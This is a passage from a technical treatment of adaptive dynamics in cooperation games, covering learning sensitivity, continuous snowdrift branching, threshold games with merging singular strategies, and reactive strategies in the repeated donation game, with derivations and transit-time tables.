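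To express this in generations, we can use the earlier population of 10,000, with a mutation probability of 0.00001 and a standard deviation of 0.01 for mutations in cooperation. At y = 0.5 and a cost of c = 0.1, a mutation of 0.4 in sensitivity changes behaviour as much as a mutation of 0.01 in cooperation, so we set the standard deviation for sensitivity to 0.4. The two populations then start moving from y = 0.5 at the same speed when c = 0.1.

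| What mutates | Stretch of cooperation | Generations, c = 0.1 | Generations, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating | 0.5 to 0.1 | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| Probability of cooperating | 0.1 to 0.01 | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.7 million | 13.3 million |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 to 0.01 | 11.9 million | 95 million |

Halving the cost doubles the times for a directly inherited probability but multiplies those for learners by eight, because the cost has three effects. First, a mutant that cooperates slightly less gains half as much from each unit of reduced cooperation. Second, learners respond less to a smaller payoff difference, so the same change in sensitivity alters behaviour half as much, which halves the mutant's advantage again. Third, each replacement moves the population's cooperation half as far.

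The longest times in the table may be unreliable. In a population of N = 10,000 with c = 0.1, once cooperation falls below about 0.02, a typical successful mutant has an advantage of less than 1/N, and neutral drift starts to matter more than selection. At c = 0.05 this happens at about 0.09, so drift outweighs selection for almost all of the last stretch. Sensitivity would then move up and down at random instead of following the equation.

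### The same endpoint at a different speed

Selection acts on cooperation in the same way in both models, since a player's payoff rises by c for each unit by which it cooperates less. The models differ in how mutations change cooperation. If sensitivity mutates by steps of a fixed typical size, the resulting steps in cooperation are proportional to cy(1 − y), so they become tiny as cooperation disappears. *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics* derives an equation of evolution in which the variance of the mutation steps may depend on the current trait. Putting the variance of the learners' steps into the equation for the ordinary donation game, where the gradient is −c, again gives −kc³y²(1 − y)².

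The same calculation works for any inherited trait z that determines a player's probability of cooperating, y = h(z). If G(y) is the selection gradient for cooperation, then

dy/dt = k[h′(z)]²G(y).

The square can't be negative, so replacing one trait with another cannot reverse the direction of evolution. If h always rises or always falls and has no flat points, the replacement also doesn't move an interior singular strategy or change the results of the two stability tests there. It stretches the axes of a pairwise invasibility plot but leaves the signs of invasion fitness the same. However, the timing depends on the square of the stretch.

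Two other traits help separate the effects of learning from those of scale. One is the logarithm of cooperation, which changes in steps of constant size if mutations change cooperation by a fixed percentage. The other is the log-odds of cooperation, ln(y/(1 − y)), which equals −cs for a learner.

| Trait that mutates by steps of constant size | Speed of decline | Time from 0.5 to 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.01 |
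|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating | kc | 0.4/(kc) | 0.09/(kc) |
| Logarithm of the probability | kcy² | 8/(kc) | 90/(kc) |
| Log-odds of cooperating | kcy²(1 − y)² | 13.3/(kc) | 95/(kc) |
| Sensitivity | kc³y²(1 − y)² | 13.3/(kc³) | 95/(kc³) |

Times from different rows are not directly comparable because k has different units in each row. But the table shows that cooperation can decline forever without learning. This happens whenever the steps in cooperation shrink fast enough near zero, as they do for the logarithm and the log-odds. The cube of the cost, however, comes from the learning rule, which multiplies sensitivity by the payoff difference.

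### When the endpoint changes too

The agreement about the endpoint is less secure than it looks, because the formula for h(z) assumes that a player's cooperation depends only on that player's own trait. This is true of learners in the donation game, but in other prisoner's dilemmas a learner also reacts to the co-player. Couto and colleagues found some of these games in which sensitivity settles at a finite value.

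These exceptions occur when defecting against a cooperator gains very little. A learner then has good reason to defect if its partner defects, but almost none if its partner cooperates. Occasional cooperation therefore makes the partner cooperate more often, and the learner can gain more from this than it loses by cooperating.

Suppose the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, -0.5 for a lone cooperator and 1.05 for a lone defector. Using these payoffs in the model of Couto and colleagues, we find that sensitivity rises from zero to about 4.2 and stays there, with players cooperating about a sixth of the time. If sensitivity starts above about 11, it rises without limit. Whether any cooperation survives can depend on which trait evolves. If players instead inherited a fixed probability of cooperating, they would evolve to full defection from any starting point, because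 defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

Even in the donation game, a small penalty on sensitivity changes where the learners end up. Couto and colleagues assumed no such penalty, to show that noisy learning can evolve without one. Suppose each unit of sensitivity lowers payoff by a small amount e, perhaps because it takes time or attention. The selection gradient becomes c²y(1 − y) − e, and sensitivity stops rising when y(1 − y) = e/c². With c = 0.1, a penalty of 0.0009 per unit is enough to hold cooperation at 10%, and no other sensitivity can invade there. If e is more than c²/4, sensitivity never rises from zero. When the probability of cooperating is inherited, the gradient stays at −c throughout the decline, so a comparably small opposing force would only slow it.

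Random behaviour also prevents full defection. Foster and colleagues let players sometimes pick an action without regard to payoffs. If such a player picks cooperation with probability m at each revision, cooperation approaches m rather than zero as sensitivity grows.

### How to justify a choice of trait

Choosing the trait that makes the algebra easiest may do little harm when predicting the direction of evolution, at least in the donation game, but when predicting how long evolution takes, the choice is an empirical claim about which differences mutations produce. Metz (2011), in *Thoughts on the geometry of meso-evolution*, describes how the genetic architecture and the developmental system supply variation, which ecology then filters. Adaptive dynamics concentrates on the filtering, so we can't infer from its payoffs whether an organism's mutations alter a probability, the logarithm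 of an amount or a rule for learning.

Comparing parents with their mutant offspring at several levels of cooperation would give the most direct evidence. If the offspring of parents who cooperate 5% of the time vary as much as those of parents who cooperate half the time, the probability of cooperating is a reasonable choice of trait. If the variation shrinks in proportion to cooperation, a logarithmic scale is better. The log-odds and the logarithm are hard to tell apart near zero, but they differ above one half, because a fixed step in the log-odds also changes the probability less as cooperation approaches 1.

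A long record of evolution could help even without data on mutations. The ratio of the times for the two stretches in the table is 0.225 for a probability, about 11 for its logarithm and about 7 for the log-odds or sensitivity. The rate factor and the cost cancel in this ratio, provided both remain constant. The test works only if the population is large enough for selection to dominate down to y = 0.01, and random variation in a single history could easily hide the difference between 7 and 11.

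We could test another effect of sensitivity within one generation by changing the cost of cooperating. Learners would adjust, while players with a fixed probability of cooperating would not. If learners have evolved to cooperate 10% of the time at a cost of 0.1, their sensitivity is about 22, and halving the cost raises their cooperation to 25% without any evolution. Selection then lowers it again, taking about 8.4 million generations to return it to 10% in the population of 10,000. A fall in the cost therefore raises learners' cooperation immediately and also slows its later decline.

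Such a response would show that the animals learn, but not that sensitivity is the trait that evolves. Couto and colleagues make their evolutionary argument only for the case where sensitivity is heritable. To apply the transit times to a real species, we would also need to know that its mutations change sensitivity in small steps whose typical size stays the same as sensitivity grows. If the steps grew in proportion to sensitivity, for instance, cooperation would decline somewhat faster but still never reach zero.

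## Diminishing returns and thresholds: stopping, splitting or lingering at intermediate cooperation

A donor in the donation game gets nothing back from its own contribution, so a mutant always gains by contributing less. Other kinds of cooperation also help the cooperator. Yeast cells, for instance, secrete an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, releasing food for both the producer and its neighbours. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) explain that a lone producer may do better than a cell that makes no enzyme and starves, even though its neighbours exploit it. When many others produce the enzyme, a cell can save the cost and still eat. Selection therefore favours investment when it is scarce and opposes it when it is plentiful, and the population may settle somewhere in between.

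### The continuous snowdrift game

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, studied this situation as a continuous snowdrift game. Two players each invest an amount between 0 and 1. Both receive a benefit B that depends on their total investment, and each pays a cost C that depends only on its own. A player who invests y against a partner who invests x earns B(x + y) − C(y), so a rare mutant has the invasion fitness

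f(y, x) = B(x + y) − C(y) − B(2x) + C(x).

Taking the slope in y at y = x gives the selection gradient

g(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x).

Investment rises as long as investing slightly more gives the investor a net gain. The selection gradient leaves out the partner's share of the extra benefit, so investment usually stops rising before it reaches the level that would be best for everyone.

The formula also works if crowding limits the population. In Kisdi (2008), *Evolution of Cooperation and Cheating*, the number of offspring is an increasing function of payoff, multiplied by a factor for population density. This factor is the same for mutants and residents, so a mutant still invades when its payoff is higher than theirs.

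If B and C are straight lines, g is a constant and there is no singular strategy, as in the donation game. With curved functions there may be a value z where g(z) = 0, and the two stability tests then compare the curvatures of B and C in different ways. For convergence stability, we change the investment of the whole population. The total investment of a pair changes twice as fast as that of each player, so the slope of the gradient is

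g′(z) = 2B″(2z) − C″(z),

which must be negative. For evolutionary stability, only the mutant's investment changes, so the total changes just as fast as the mutant's own investment. The second derivative of invasion fitness is

B″(2z) − C″(z),

and this must be negative too. The factor of 2 is the only difference between the conditions, and it is easy to misplace. Hauert's review *Evolutionary Dynamics* prints it in the general form of the second condition as well, although the quadratic version a page later is correct.

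The simplest curved functions are quadratic. Let B(s) = b₁s + b₂s² and C(x) = c₁x + c₂x². Then

g(x) = b₁ − c₁ + (4b₂ − 2c₂)x,

z = (c₁ − b₁)/(4b₂ − 2c₂).

If z lies between 0 and 1, it is convergence stable when 2b₂ < c₂ and evolutionarily stable when b₂ < c₂. A population therefore evolves to z and can then branch if 2b₂ < c₂ < b₂. This is possible only if b₂ and c₂ are both negative, so that each extra unit of investment adds less benefit and less cost than the one before. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, point out that branching never happens in the quadratic snowdrift game if each extra unit costs more than the one before.

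### One gradient, two outcomes

Doebeli and Hauert give an example that branches, with B(s) = 6s − 1.4s² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x². Its gradient is

g(x) = 1.44 − 2.4x,

which is zero at x = 0.6. Full defection is not absorbing here, because g(0) is positive and cooperation evolves even from nothing. The slope of −2.4 makes 0.6 convergence stable, but the second derivative of invasion fitness is −2.8 + 3.2 = 0.4, so mutants on both sides can invade.

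In a population that invests 0.6, a resident's marginal benefit and marginal cost are both 2.64. A mutant that invests 0.7 has a marginal benefit of 2.36 and a marginal cost of 2.32, so it gains by investing more than the residents. For a mutant that invests 0.5, the marginal cost is higher than the marginal benefit, so it gains by investing less. But if everyone invested 0.7, the marginal benefit would fall to 2.08, below the marginal cost of 2.32, and selection would push the population back toward 0.6.

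If the two quadratic terms become −s² and −0.8x², the gradient g(x) is still 1.44 − 2.4x, but the outcome changes. The second derivative is now −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, so similar mutants can no longer invade.

| | Branching game | Stable game |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit B(s) | 6s − 1.4s² | 6s − s² |
| Cost C(x) | 4.56x − 1.6x² | 4.56x − 0.8x² |
| Selection gradient | 1.44 − 2.4x | 1.44 − 2.4x |
| Fitness of a mutant y at z = 0.6 | 0.2(y − 0.6)² | −0.2(y − 0.6)² |
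| Average payoff if everyone invests 0.6 | 3.02 | 3.31 |
| Average payoff of a stable mix of investments 0 and 1 | 2.69 | 3.10 |

Until the population gets close to 0.6, the canonical equation predicts the same path for both games. Its solution is

x(t) = 0.6 + (x₀ − 0.6) exp(−2.4kt).

The distance from 0.6 shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of 1/(2.4k). This is about 83,000 generations when k = 0.000005, the value for the population of 10,000 in the donation game. A population that starts at zero covers half the distance in 58,000 generations and comes within 0.01 of the endpoint after 341,000. Of these, 192,000 are spent going from 0.1 to 0.01 away. The gradients here are far larger than in the donation game with a cost of 0.1, so dividing all the payoffs by ten would give a fairer comparison, and would multiply these times by ten. For any smooth B and C, the time constant near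 a convergence stable z is 1/(k|2B″(2z) − C″(z)|).

Finite mutations have little effect on this approach until its very end. If the population is at a distance d below 0.6, a mutant with step s has fitness s(2.4d − 0.2s) in the stable game. A mutant that steps toward 0.6 therefore has an advantage if its step is less than 12d, even if it overshoots considerably. In the branching game the fitness is s(2.4d + 0.2s), so mutants that step away from 0.6 can invade only if their steps are larger than 12d. With a typical step of 0.01, these mutants have an advantage only once the population is within about 0.001 of the singular strategy.

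### Splitting and merging

Once a population contains two types, with investments x₁ and x₂ and x₁ > x₂, the single-type gradient no longer applies. In a quadratic game, the payoff of any investment y against this mixture is a parabola in y with second derivative 2(b₂ − c₂). If the two types coexist in equilibrium, they have equal payoffs, so the parabola has its vertex halfway between them. Its slope is then (b₂ − c₂)(x₁ − x₂) at the higher type and −(b₂ − c₂)(x₁ − x₂) at the lower type. Selection therefore drives the types apart if b₂ > c₂ and brings them together if b₂ < c₂.

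Sasaki and Okada give separate equations for the two types, and adding their speeds gives a simple result. Each type produces mutants in proportion to its share of the population, and the shares add up to 1. The gap D = x₁ − x₂ therefore obeys

dD/dt = k(b₂ − c₂)D.

In the branching game, the gap between the two types grows exponentially with a time constant of 5/k, or one million generations, which is twelve times the time constant of the approach to 0.6. The gap takes about 2.9 million generations to widen from 0.045 to 0.8. By then the higher type has reached the maximum investment of 1, and the lower type needs another half million generations to fall from 0.2 to zero. The population ends up with 59% full cooperators and 41% full defectors.

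The time before a gap of 0.045 opens is harder to predict, because the start of the split depends on drift as well as selection. A mutant 0.01 away from the singular strategy has an advantage of only 0.00002. In a population of 10,000, chance outweighs selection until the advantage reaches about 0.0001, roughly 0.022 from the singular strategy.

Doebeli and Hauert simulated all the outcomes of the quadratic game with 10,000 individuals and mutations with a standard deviation of 0.005. The populations branched, stopped or moved to an edge, as predicted from the gradient and second derivative. These simulations do not test the timing either, because about 100 mutants arose per generation.

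The average investment hardly changes during the split, going from 0.6 to 0.59, so someone tracking only the average would miss it. The average payoff falls from 3.02 to 2.69, although full cooperation would give everyone 3.44. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback called this outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune". Everyone benefits from their own investment, yet evolution produces a population in which some invest heavily and others invest nothing.

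In the stable game, two types converge instead of one type splitting. If only full cooperation and full defection are allowed, as in the traditional snowdrift game, the stable game's payoffs produce a lasting mixture with 62% cooperators. If investment can change in small steps, the gap between the two types shrinks with a time constant of one million generations. Sasaki and Okada found that one type may die out on the way, after which the other evolves to the singular strategy alone. Merging raises the average payoff in this example, but they also found games in which gradual evolution leads to less cooperation or a lower payoff than the traditional mixture.

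With more complicated benefit and cost functions, the two types can stop evolving before they reach the extremes. Hauert's online tutorial *The origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004) combines the benefit b(1 − exp(−s)) with the cost ln(cx + 1). The population branches, and the higher-investing type stops at an investment of about 2.1, well inside the permitted range. With a square-root benefit and the same cost function, the game has both a branching point and a singular strategy near 4 that repels single-type populations. A population that starts below 4 evolves down to the branching point and splits, and its higher-investing type then climbs past 4 to the maximum. The repelling strategy does not block this climb because its position was calculated for a population in which everyone invests the same amount.

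### Larger groups and thresholds

If groups of n players form at random, a mutant who invests y among residents who invest x earns B((n − 1)x + y) − C(y), and the selection gradient is B′(nx) − C′(x). At z, the slope of the gradient is nB″(nz) − C″(z), and the second derivative of invasion fitness is B″(nz) − C″(z). Branching requires the slope to be negative and the second derivative to be positive, so nB″(nz) < C″(z) < B″(nz). This condition covers a wider range of curvatures in larger groups.

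With a constant cost c per unit invested, C″ is zero and both tests depend only on the sign of B″. The singular strategy is stable when returns diminish and repelling when they accelerate. The total investment at which B′ equals c does not depend on group size, so the singular investment per member is lower in larger groups. *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* describes a model of bacteria that make a shared product, in which the stable investment declines as groups grow. When returns accelerate, the repelling investment also declines, so a wider range of starting points leads to full cooperation.

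Returns can increase up to a threshold and diminish beyond it, which makes the benefit curve S-shaped. *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells* argues that this shape is realistic for growth factors, because cell signalling often switches on over a narrow range of concentrations. A population with an S-shaped benefit can have a repelling singular strategy where the curve steepens and a stable one where it flattens.

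The resting point disappears if the benefit curve is never steep enough to offset the cost. For the benefit b/(1 + exp(−β(s − T))), where T is the threshold and β sets the steepness, the slope is at most bβ/4, so a well-mixed group can have singular strategies only if b/c is at least 4/β. On the networks that Luo and colleagues studied, this critical ratio is n/(n + 2) times as large. If the threshold is low enough, the curve may already be steep enough at zero investment for cooperation to evolve from nothing.

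Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, compared a strict threshold with a smooth, S-shaped one in well-mixed populations. With a strict threshold, contributing exactly the required amount was a fragile endpoint that players who contributed nothing could invade. The S-shaped benefit could support a robust endpoint at which players contributed more than half.

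### When two singular strategies merge

A game with five players shows how a threshold can also delay defection. Let the trait x be the probability of cooperating again. Every player receives 1/3 if at least three of the five cooperate, and each cooperator pays c. One player's cooperation makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four cooperate, which happens with probability 6x²(1 − x)². The gradient is therefore

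g(x) = 2x²(1 − x)² − c.

The first term is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.125. If c = 0.12, the gradient is zero at 0.43, which repels nearby populations, and at 0.57, which attracts them. As c increases, these two singular strategies move closer together. They merge at 0.5 when c reaches 0.125, and at any higher cost the gradient is negative everywhere.

The second derivative of invasion fitness is zero in this game because a player's payoff is linear in its own probability of cooperating. When residents cooperate with probability 0.57, every rare mutant earns the same payoff as they do. Players with different probabilities can drift in, but selection opposes any large shift in the average. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* uses the same comparison between the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, but for populations in which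 each player always does one or the other. Those populations have the same interior resting points but evolve at a different speed.

Just past the merger, the population has nowhere to stop on its way to full defection. But it still slows down around 0.5, where the gradient is almost zero. Writing e for the amount by which c exceeds 0.125, we can approximate the gradient near 0.5 by

g(x) = −(e + a(x − 0.5)²), with a = 1.

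The constant a measures how quickly selection becomes stronger away from the middle. If we use this formula over the whole range from 0 to 1, integrating 1/(k|g(x)|) gives the transit time

T = (2/(k√(ae))) arctan(0.5√(a/e)).

The following times are for k = 0.000005:

| Cost c | e | From 1 to 0 | From 0.75 to 0.25 | From 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | 0.04 | 2.4 million | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |
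| 0.135 | 0.01 | 5.5 million | 4.8 million | 3.1 million |
| 0.1275 | 0.0025 | 11.8 million | 11.0 million | 8.9 million |

With e = 0.0025, the population spends three quarters of its time on the middle fifth of the path. The exact gradient of the five-player game gives slightly longer totals, 5.8 million generations for e = 0.01 and 12.2 million for e = 0.0025.

When e is small, the arctangent is close to π/2 and the transit time is roughly π/(k√(ae)), so dividing e by four doubles the time. Here, lowering the cost from 0.135 to 0.1275, a reduction of less than 6%, is enough to do this. In the one-shot donation game, the same reduction would lengthen the decline by only 6%. At a cost of 0.1275, cooperation would vanish from that game in about 1.6 million generations, so the threshold makes the decline more than seven times as long but doesn't change its endpoint.

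*Beneficial laggards* reports simulations of threshold games in which cooperation was stable up to a critical cost and quickly fell to zero above it. The paper calls this cost the hysteresis point. Hysteresis means that reversing a change does not reverse its effect. In the five-player game, full defection is absorbing at any positive cost because a lone cooperator never reaches the threshold. A population that has lost cooperation will therefore not recover it by small mutations if the cost falls. The decline can still be reversed while cooperation lingers near 0.5. If the cost fell from 0.1275 to 0.12, the singular strategies at 0.43 and 0.57 would reappear, and any population still above 0.43 would evolve toward 0.57.

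### Telling a slow decline from a resting point

At the slowest point, with e = 0.0025, the expected speed is 0.0000000125 per generation. Over a million generations, selection would move the trait down by 0.0125, about the size of one successful mutational step. Neutral drift alone would cause about ten replacements in that time, with a typical net change of 0.03 in either direction. A million-generation record of one population would therefore look like random movement around a stable level. Because of drift, some populations would also leave the slow stretch millions of generations before others.

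Simulations can mislead in the same way. Luo and colleagues used a mutation probability of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.01 and 10,000 individuals, which gives k = 0.005. For the five-player game, the canonical equation then predicts that a population with e = 0.01 reaches zero after about 5,500 generations. With e = 0.0025, it would still be at 0.42 after 10,000 generations, when Luo and colleagues ended their runs. Anyone who stopped there might report stable intermediate cooperation. When we know the payoffs, we can avoid this mistake by calculating the sign of g on both sides of the apparent resting point.

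Slow evolution alone does not show that a population is only lingering at an intermediate level of cooperation, because evolution toward a stable level is also slow just before the two singular strategies merge. If c = 0.1225, for example, the population has a stable level of cooperation near 0.55 but approaches it with a time constant of about two million generations. Near a stable level, the speed keeps falling in proportion to the remaining distance. In a population that is only lingering, the speed falls to a minimum of ke and then rises again as the trait moves past the slowest point. The two patterns can look alike until the population has passed that point.

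Starting several populations at different levels gives an earlier answer, if the levels are well chosen. Populations that start at 0.5 should on average rise when c is 0.1225 and fall when c is 0.1275. In both cases, populations that start at 0.7 fall because they are above any resting point, and those that start at 0.3 fall because they are below the repelling strategy. A test that uses only large displacements could therefore miss a narrow region of attraction.

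Competition between types would avoid the long wait, but it requires precise measurements. In a population that cooperates with probability 0.5, with c = 0.1275, a mutant that cooperates with probability 0.4 has an advantage of only 0.00025, and one at 0.6 has an equal disadvantage. With c = 0.1225, the signs reverse.

One could also raise the mutation probability. A lingering population would then leave the slow stretch sooner, while a population at a stable level would stay there.

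## Repeated games with reactive strategies: one game, three kinds of endpoint

In the snowdrift and threshold games, cooperation can survive because cooperators benefit from their own contributions. In a repeated donation game, the benefit comes from the other player, who may cooperate in return. *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1990) uses adaptive dynamics to study how such responses evolve. Players follow reactive strategies, cooperating with probability p if the co-player cooperated in the previous round and with probability q if the co-player defected. When the game goes on indefinitely, the first move stops mattering, so the pair (p, q) fully describes a strategy, and the possible strategies form the unit square.

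"Always defect" is the corner (0, 0) of the square, and "always cooperate" is the corner (1, 1). Tit-for-tat, at (1, 0), copies the co-player's last move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which each game lasted 200 rounds (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Strategies (1, q) with q above zero are generous versions of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperate after a defection.

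### Why c/b is the boundary

Let r = p − q, the amount by which a player is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Suppose a mutant (p′, q′) meets residents (p, q). If the mutant cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the resident cooperates in a fraction

y = q + rx.

Two residents cooperate equally often, so setting x = y = s gives the long-run level of cooperation in the population,

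s = q/(1 − r).

The mutant earns by − cx, which equals bq + (br − c)x. Its invasion fitness is therefore

f = (br − c)(x − s).

Each extra act of cooperation lowers the mutant's payoff by c, but it also raises the resident's probability of cooperating in the next round by r, which adds br to the mutant's payoff on average. A mutant therefore gains by cooperating more than the residents do if r is above c/b, and by cooperating less if r is below c/b. LaPorte and Nowak show that this holds for every reactive mutant, however different from the residents, if we rank strategies by how much they cooperate with themselves.

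To get the speed of evolution, we need to know how much a small change in p′ or q′ alters x. A change in p′ affects only the rounds after the resident cooperated, a fraction s of the total, and a change in q′ affects only the remaining 1 − s. Each altered move then has an echo. It changes the resident's next move by r and the mutant's own move after that by r², and so on, which multiplies the effect by 1 + r² + r⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − r²). Since 1 − s = (1 − p)/(1 − r), the canonical equation becomes

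dp/dt = k(br − c)q/((1 − r)²(1 + r))

dq/dt = k(br − c)(1 − p)/((1 − r)²(1 + r)),

provided p and q mutate independently and by steps of the same typical size. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the payoff gradient for two players with different strategies, and it reduces to the same expressions when the strategies are equal.

Both traits rise when r is above c/b and fall when it is below. Neither changes on the line r = c/b, because the strategies there are equalizers, meaning that the mutant's payoff does not depend on x. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) proved in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that equalizers are also the only interior resting points for strategies that remember both players' last moves.

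### Circles around tit-for-tat

The two equations share a factor, so the rates of change of p and q are always in the ratio q to 1 − p. The line from tit-for-tat, at (1, 0), to the population runs 1 − p to the left and q upward, so the population moves at right angles to it. The population therefore stays at a constant distance R from tit-for-tat and moves along an arc of a circle centred there.

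We can then replace p and q by this distance and an angle θ:

1 − p = R cos θ, q = R sin θ.

Cooperation becomes s = sin θ/(sin θ + cos θ), which doesn't contain R. It is zero at θ = 0, where the arc meets the edge q = 0, and 1 at θ = 90°, where the arc meets the edge p = 1. The other quantity we need is

r = 1 − R(cos θ + sin θ).

The sum in brackets is 1 at both ends of the arc and √2 in the middle. So r is highest (1 − R) when cooperation is complete or absent, and lowest (1 − R√2) when players cooperate half the time. We can classify all the outcomes by comparing c/b with these two values.

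If R is above 1 − c/b, r is below c/b along the whole arc, and the population evolves to full defection from any starting point. If R is also above 1, the population first reaches the edge p = 0, then moves down it to "always defect". If R is below (1 − c/b)/√2, r is above c/b everywhere on the arc, and the population evolves to full cooperation.

Between these radii, the arc crosses the line of equalizers twice. Cooperation falls in the middle section of the arc and rises in the two outer sections. The crossing with less than 50% cooperation therefore attracts the population from both sides, and the crossing with more than 50% repels it. With c/b = 0.1 and R = 0.75, for example, a population that starts above 81% cooperation evolves to 100%, and one that starts below 81% evolves to 19%, at about p = 0.27 and q = 0.17.

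If the starting strategy is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, the areas of these regions give the chance of each outcome:

| Where the population settles | c/b = 0.1 | c/b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 36% | 29% |
| An equalizer, with cooperation below 50% | 27% | 22% |
| Full defection | 36% | 50% |

The population reaches either edge in finite time, but it approaches an equalizer without ever reaching it. In the example with R = 0.75 and b = 1, the distance to the equalizer shrinks with a time constant of 1.6/k, or about 320,000 generations for the population of 10,000 used in earlier examples (k = 0.000005).

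Equalizers are weak resting points. Selection returns the population to the line if it strays along its arc, but no mutant has a disadvantage while the residents are on the line. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, tested this kind of weakness in a donation game with a third, half-cooperative action. They generated 100 equilibria of each type and exposed each in a population of 100 to 100,000 random mutants. Mutants invaded equalizers more often than any other type.

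### Endpoints that are stretches of an edge

A population that evolves to full defection usually doesn't end up at the strategy "always defect". An arc with radius R meets the edge q = 0 at p = 1 − R, so the defecting endpoint can be any strategy (p, 0) with p below c/b. Players with p = 0.08, for example, would sometimes cooperate in response to cooperation, but their opponents never cooperate. Once two such players both defect, they defect in every later round, so p has no effect on their behaviour and selection does not act on it, though it keeps q at zero.

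The cooperating endpoint is also a line segment, made up of the strategies (1, q) with q below 1 − c/b. Everyone there cooperates, so q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defects, never affects play.

Neutral drift can move a population along either stretch and eventually off its end. On the defecting edge, p may drift past c/b. A mutant that occasionally cooperates would then earn enough in return to spread, and cooperation would start to evolve. García and van Veelen describe the same kind of process at the other end of the square, which they call an indirect invasion. Players who always cooperate do as well among tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat does, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

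A population that leaves the defecting edge just above c/b follows an arc of radius just below 1 − c/b and stops almost at once at an equalizer with very little cooperation. It reaches full cooperation only if p first drifts beyond 1 − (1 − c/b)/√2, which is 0.36 when c/b is 0.1. But a population that leaves the cooperating edge follows an arc of radius above 1 − c/b, so it goes all the way to full defection.

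Neutral mutants replace the residents at a rate equal to the mutation probability, whatever the population size. If mutations of p alone arise with probability 0.00001 per birth and have a standard deviation of 0.01, a population that starts at "always defect" takes an average of 10 million generations to drift to p = 0.1. Drifting the whole cooperating stretch, from q = 0 to q = 0.9, takes 810 million, because the time grows with the square of the distance. With c/b = 0.2, the distances are 0.2 and 0.8, and the averages are 40 million and 640 million generations. A lower cost therefore makes the defecting endpoint easier to escape and the cooperating one last longer.

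These figures assume that players never make mistakes. Wolfe and Plotkin keep p and q between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is small, so even habitual defectors cooperate occasionally and p is no longer neutral. Below the boundary, selection slowly lowers p toward its minimum. With ε = 0.001, b = 1, c = 0.1 and p near 0.05, a mutation of 0.01 in p changes the payoff by only about 0.0000005. Drift would still dominate in a population of 10,000, but selection would begin to matter in one of a few million.

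Differences in p between individuals may matter more than drift of the whole population. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who each adjusted their strategy in whatever direction raised their payoff, with c/b = 0.5. The canonical equation doesn't cover this case, because the players learn and many strategies are present at once. In every simulation, q fell to its minimum first. If everyone learned at the same speed, p then fell too, and the population ended at "always defect". If learning speeds varied, some slow learners still had a high p when q reached its minimum. They made it worthwhile for others to cooperate, and the population moved to a generous form of tit-for-tat. The outcome depends on how p is distributed around the boundary, so the average p would not have predicted it.

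### How long the decline takes

Cooperation depends only on θ, so the transit time between two levels of cooperation is a single integral along the arc:

T = ∫ (1 − r)²(1 + r)/(k|br − c|) dθ, with r = 1 − R(cos θ + sin θ).

At 90% cooperation θ is 83.7°, and at 10% it is 6.3°. Take R = 0.95, which leads to full defection at both c/b = 0.1 and c/b = 0.2. The population starts at about (0.90, 0.94), passes through (0.33, 0.67) when players cooperate half the time, and reaches 10% at (0.06, 0.10). With b = 1 and k = 0.000005, the times in generations are:

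| Stretch of cooperation | c/b = 0.1 | c/b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 75% | 211,000 | 144,000 |
| 75% to 25% | 559,000 | 444,000 |
| 25% to 10% | 211,000 | 144,000 |
| 90% to 10%, repeated game | 980,000 | 732,000 |
| 90% to 10%, one-shot game | 1,600,000 | 800,000 |

The first and third rows agree because of a symmetry of the donation game. Swapping cooperation with defection and running time backward turns one evolutionary path into another. LaPorte and colleagues found this symmetry for strategies that remember one round, and *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) extended it to longer memories. On a circular arc, the symmetry exchanges the two halves, so the fall from 90% to 50% takes exactly as long as the fall from 50% to 10%.

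Doubling the cost c shortens the decline by only a quarter, whereas in the one-shot game it halves the time. This is because r is negative along this whole path, meaning that the players reward defectors by being more likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation. At 50% cooperation, r is −0.34, so a mutant that defects once more saves c and also gains 0.34b from the co-player's next move. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the second gain is over three times the first, so doubling c adds little to the total. The reward for defecting also explains why cooperation declines faster here than in the one-shot game, even though the players meet repeatedly.

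The population spends most of its time between 75% and 25% cooperation because that range is most of the distance, even though cooperation falls faster there than near the edges. With c/b = 0.1, it falls at a rate of 0.19k at the halfway point but only 0.12k at 90% and 10%, and it slows further near the edges. The fall from 10% to zero takes another 239,000 generations, longer than the fall from 25% to 10%. The cost also matters most near the edges, where r is close to the boundary. Doubling the cost raises the speed by 23% at the halfway point, by 67% at 10% cooperation and threefold on arrival at zero.

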